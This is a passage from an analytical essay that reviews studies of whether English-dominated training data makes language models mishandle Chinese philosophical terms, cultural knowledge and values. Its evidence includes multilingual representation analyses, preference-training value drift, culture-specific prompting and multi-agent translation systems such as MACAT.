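A language model processes text through a series of layers. Researchers can apply the model's final step to a middle layer's output to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. *LinguaMap* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind, in which models such as Llama 2 passed through English-like states even when the question and answer were in another language.

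Llama 2's training text was about 90% English, so its behaviour may not be typical. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) examined a model based on Qwen. The model's internal states for English were closer to those for widely used languages than to those for rarer ones, which the paper interprets as convergence towards English. But the paper measured closeness by cosine similarity, which gives the same value whether Chinese is compared with English or English with Chinese. The result is therefore equally consistent with a space that all the languages share.

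Training a model without English is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They also trained one on the other four languages alone. They then looked for features, which are internal patterns that become active for particular content, and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages:

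H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's activity in language l. The researchers scaled H so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers had the most widely shared features. The model that had never seen English showed the same pattern, so a shared space can form without English. Harrasse and colleagues accept that a mostly English model may still align that space with English. Their models were also tiny compared with commercial chatbots.

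The reasoning that some models write out before answering isn't always in English either. *HealMed* (2026) found that HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a Chinese medical model, wrote all 15 of its reasoning passages for Chinese questions mainly in Chinese, but all seven for Thai questions mainly in English. On school mathematics problems in Chinese, Takase and Honda found that Qwen3-32B did slightly better when reasoning in Chinese (89.6%) than in English (87.6%), while Google's Gemma 3 did better in English (89.2% against 84.8%).

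None of these experiments tested *dao* or *ren*. Even if a model's internal state for *ren* is close to its state for "benevolence", that state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can hold much more information than one English word. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with new *xiehouyu* riddles, which also counts against the third premise, because an English paraphrase would lose the puns.

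### What preference training can change

Companies rarely say much about who rates their models' answers, and American companies hire raters in many countries, so outsiders can't easily check whether Western raters are pushing the models towards Western answers. Researchers can, however, measure how much training on these ratings changes a model's values.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on sample conversations and then on preferences. At intervals they asked each model questions from a set of 550, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

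The sample conversations had the larger effect. One set, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers. Training on WildChat raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all the increase in the first tenth of training. Training on another set, Alpaca, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

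Preference training usually changed the model's values less, because the preferred and rejected answers in a popular dataset expressed similar values. Still, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's values substantially.

Western raters could therefore influence a model's values, but mainly when the answers they compare express different values. The study didn't vary the raters' nationality, and its published examples concern immigration, abortion and climate change rather than duties to parents.

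The experiment also suggests how a Chinese-made model could acquire American habits. The Qwen3 models also became more neutral after training on GPT-3.5's conversations. Chinese developers publish little about their own sample conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many came from American chatbots. Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast they found between Western "autonomy" and Chinese "harmony" to both the original training text and human feedback, but comparing finished models can't separate the effects of the two.

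### English captions

The companies behind the strongest image models don't publish what share of their captions is in English. The best evidence on the fifth premise is still the 2023 experiment in which Stable Diffusion improved after extra training on pictures from the Chinese-language web. The researchers had translated the captions into English, so the improvement didn't require Chinese captions.

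English captions can still cause particular mistakes, such as confusing the two meanings of "crane". They may also describe brushwork poorly. InkIdeator gave Midjourney fuller descriptions, which made its pictures more relevant but no more faithful to Chinese aesthetics. English training data seems unlikely to be a general barrier, though, because Google's and OpenAI's models scored slightly higher than ByteDance's Seedream for the style of their Tang poem pictures.

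### Three other explanations

English training data has at least three rivals as an explanation, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| English training data | Models that learned from more Chinese text make fewer errors |
| Classical Chinese is hard | Every model does worse on classical than on modern Chinese, even in tasks without English |
| Models choose safe, general words | Models flatten technical terms but can explain them when asked |
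| The tests are faulty | Many errors disappear when a person checks them |

Several explanations could be true at once. The difficulty of Classical Chinese clearly matters, since GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE-4 both beat students on modern texts and lost to them on classical ones. Translation from classical into modern Chinese is a useful test because neither text is in English, so an awkward English equivalent can't be the reason for a low score. *Efficiently Building a Domain-Specific Large Language Model from Scratch* (2025) reports BLEU scores on this task of 23.03 for Baidu Translate and 19.67 for Xunzi, a specialised Classical Chinese model. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and counts short runs of words shared with a human translation, so it isn't the percentage of the translation that is correct.

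The difficulty of classical Chinese doesn't explain all the failures. It can't explain why GPT-4o had trouble identifying who wrote famous Tang poems, because Chinese models did well on the same poems. Nor can it explain the results of questionnaires written in modern English or Chinese.

In a passage from the *Huangdi Neijing*, a Chinese medical classic, the character 甘 ("sweet") names a class of substances with a particular effect on the body. *Worlds Within Words* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that baseline systems translated it as "sweet foods" or "sweet flavors", which replaces a technical term with an everyday one. The baselines included the Chinese-made DeepSeek-V3, so this problem isn't confined to American models.

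Faulty tests also account for some reported failures. *WikiOriginQA* (October 2026) found that models answered more accurately when the knowledge came from English articles or had spread into English. This seems to support the first premise, although the researchers caution that the other questions may have been harder. The marking was also unreliable. On 108 questions based on Japanese articles, an exact-match program marked GPT-5 wrong on 79 and Qwen3-235B wrong on 101. When the researchers checked these by hand, they found that many were problems with translation or romanisation. Similarly, respected human translators had made many of the choices that Dong and colleagues criticised in ChatGPT's translation of the *Analects*.

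### When a better prompt is enough

Attempts to fix these failures can also help identify their cause. If a few extra words in the prompt correct an answer without giving it away, the model already had the knowledge. If only new training text corrects it, the knowledge was probably missing.

When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, which is right for most American pumpkins. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale, in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali. Their questions had two options, and the prompt sometimes began with "I live in" and the name of a country. These are the shares of answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B that suited the local culture:

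| Task | Country not named (%) | Country named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| Personal names | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench, a test of cultural facts | 75.2 | 86.0 |

Some of this improvement comes from clearer questions, since "a common name here" is ambiguous when a person writing in French could be in Paris or Montreal. With two options, a model could also succeed by avoiding the American one. But the researchers got part of the improvement by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, and a version of this also worked when the options came from several cultures. Gemma therefore seems to have had local knowledge that it often failed to use.

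Naming the country had a cost, since it made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

The study didn't include Chinese, but other research suggests that models' knowledge of China can also be easier to draw out in Chinese. In *CultureScope* (2025), many models answered questions about Chinese culture better in Chinese than in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), which covered 14 languages, accuracy with English prompts was 36.40%, 8.08% lower than with prompts in the original languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models used different cultural information when asked the same question in another language. Someone who asks about *ren* in English may therefore get a worse answer than the model could give. But Chinese prompts gave no advantage on the moral dilemmas in CMoralEval.

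Asking a model to explain a term tests whether it understood the term but chose a bland translation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-3.5 in *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models*. A senior translator marked the errors in 100 sentences for each of six translation directions, and the researchers then asked the model to explain the items it had mistranslated. It correctly explained only 4 of 25 (16%) from Chinese to English and 5 of 19 (26%) from English to Chinese.

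GPT-3.5's errors usually came from misreading the Chinese, and only a few came from choosing safe words. Explaining difficult words before translating raised its Chinese-to-English score, an automated estimate of quality, from 72.22 to 73.25.

The researchers selected hard sentences from general translation tests. GPT-3.5 is also outdated, and current models might explain far more of their own mistakes. A researcher could ask a chatbot what 上達 means in *Analects* 14.23 before asking for a translation. A model that explained it as moral progress and then wrote "reach high positions" would have understood the passage but translated it badly.

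Some prompts supply the missing knowledge, so an improvement is weaker evidence that the model already had it. Han (2025), in *Conveying Imagistic Thinking in TCM Translation*, gave DeepSeek V3.1 experts' notes on the metaphors in four passages of the *Huangdi Neijing*. ChatGPT and Gemini, playing three kinds of reader, scored the revised translations higher than DeepSeek's first attempts and two human versions. The result can't show whether DeepSeek understood the metaphors without the notes.

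### When models need more text

The best evidence that missing training text causes gaps in a model's knowledge comes from Japanese. Takase and Honda compared models before and after developers trained them further on Japanese text. After another 210 billion tokens of Japanese, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 30.7 to 58.3 on one set of questions about Japanese culture, and from 27.5 to 65.5 on another. Sarashina, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, scored 52.0 and 68.2 on the same tests, while a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored only 26.8 and 49.9.

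Across the models, the cultural score followed a rough rule:

score ≈ a + b × log(parameters × Japanese tokens)

Each doubling of the training effort spent on Japanese therefore raised scores by about the same amount. This relationship accounted for 57% of the variation in scores, so other causes could account for much of the rest. One Qwen model hardly improved on the cultural tests after training on 18 billion more tokens. The tests covered facts about Japan, not the interpretation of old philosophical terms.

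If Chinese works the same way, the amount of Chinese text in the training data would help explain why Chinese-made models recall more poems and authors. Lyu and colleagues similarly argue that sparse data on Taiwanese terms may partly explain why models gave mainland ones.

But extra classical text hasn't reliably produced good Classical Chinese models, as the low benchmark scores of Xunzi and TongGu show. These results suggest that adding more classical text isn't enough, though it may still help, since both models are small and training on one kind of text can weaken a model's other skills.

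Another way to supply missing knowledge is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts and adds relevant passages to the prompt. *Benchmarking LLMs for Translating Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) found existing models inadequate for the task and proposed retrieving background knowledge about the poems. But *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 language groups and found that retrieval brought limited and uneven gains on rare cultural facts. In *CultureScope*, models did worse with a small amount of outside knowledge than with none.

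Retrieval for philosophy also requires someone to choose the commentaries. *The Role of Human Agency in AI-Assisted Classical Chinese Translation* (2025) used retrieval with DeepSeek R1 to translate a Buddhist text, and argues that the choice of reference texts significantly changed the translation. A system that retrieved only Wang Bi's commentary would give a one-sided account of the *Daodejing*, even if its quotations were accurate. *Graphilosophy* partly avoids this by storing several meanings of *ren* and *li* and allowing for more commentators, but its main source is still one modern Vietnamese commentary.

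### Translation by several agents

Some systems divide translation among several AI agents, each with its own task. In 2025, *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* presented TransAgents, a system for long texts. TransAgents scored lower than other systems on a version of BLEU, but people and language models preferred its translations to GPT-4's and to human reference translations. However, in one of the comparisons, evaluators judged only the quality and cultural suitability of the translated text, so they could have preferred a fluent mistranslation.

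MACAT, a 2026 system by He and colleagues, is designed to translate classical texts. A program first checks each segment for culturally specific terms, such as those of *yin* and *yang* theory or Confucian ethics. If it finds any, the system prepares short notes from a set of rules, and a language model adds its own. The model writes its notes three times, and the system keeps only terms that come up consistently. The system then produces up to six translations of the segment, and a quality-scoring program picks one. Another agent can smooth the transitions between segments.

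With DeepSeek-V3 as the translator, MACAT raised the overall score from 7.053 to 7.752 on a set of medical texts and *Analects* chapters. GPT-5.4 did this marking. Specialists also rated five translations, three of medical texts into English and two from the *Analects* into Portuguese:

| Criterion | GPT-5.4: DeepSeek alone | GPT-5.4: with MACAT | Specialists: DeepSeek alone | Specialists: with MACAT |
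|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 7.09 | 7.44 | 7.07 | 7.87 |
| Readability | 7.98 | 8.44 | 7.87 | 7.80 |
| Fidelity | 6.62 | 7.13 | 7.53 | 7.47 |
| Cultural preservation | 7.95 | 8.28 | 7.60 | 8.47 |
| Explanation of cultural terms | 4.96 | 6.73 | 6.53 | 8.00 |

The biggest gains were in explaining cultural terms, which He and colleagues built the system to do. GPT-5.4 also rated the translations as more faithful, but the specialists didn't. MACAT's translations probably give a foreign reader more information without being more accurate.

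MACAT gives mixed evidence about the cause. DeepSeek received no new training, so any improvement from its own notes came from knowledge it already had. The rule-based notes may have added knowledge that DeepSeek lacked, and the total score combines both effects.

### Facts and values

Chinese-made models of late 2025 were more accurate than American ones on facts about Chinese literature, yet the comparison of 20 models found that both groups' values were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. English training data might explain both results. Factual accuracy probably depends on the amount of Chinese text. Chinese made up 16.2% of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens, or nearly 3 trillion, about seven times as much as Llama 3.1 had. The values in a model's answers, such as those about divorce, may depend more on the balance between languages. About three-quarters of Qwen's training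 text was English, so the model could have learned many more Chinese facts and still answered like an American.

This theory has two problems. Chinese prompts had only a small effect in the 20-model study. If the balance of languages mattered so much, they would make the model rely more on Chinese text and greatly weaken the American lean. The theory also depends on Chinese text expressing the same values as Chinese survey respondents, but people who write a lot online are probably younger and more urban than the population as a whole.

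The sample conversations used in training are another possible cause. If developers in both countries used similar conversations, perhaps including some from American chatbots, their chatbots could express similar values even if the earlier training text had different mixes of languages. Chinese-made models could still be more accurate about Tang poetry, because that knowledge would come from the earlier text.

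Researchers could test this by giving the values questionnaires, in both English and Chinese, to open Qwen and Llama models before and after training on the sample conversations. They could compare the probabilities that the earlier versions assign to each rating. If those versions already show the American lean, the original training text is the more likely cause. If the lean appears only after training on the sample conversations, adding more Chinese books to the original training text probably wouldn't remove it.
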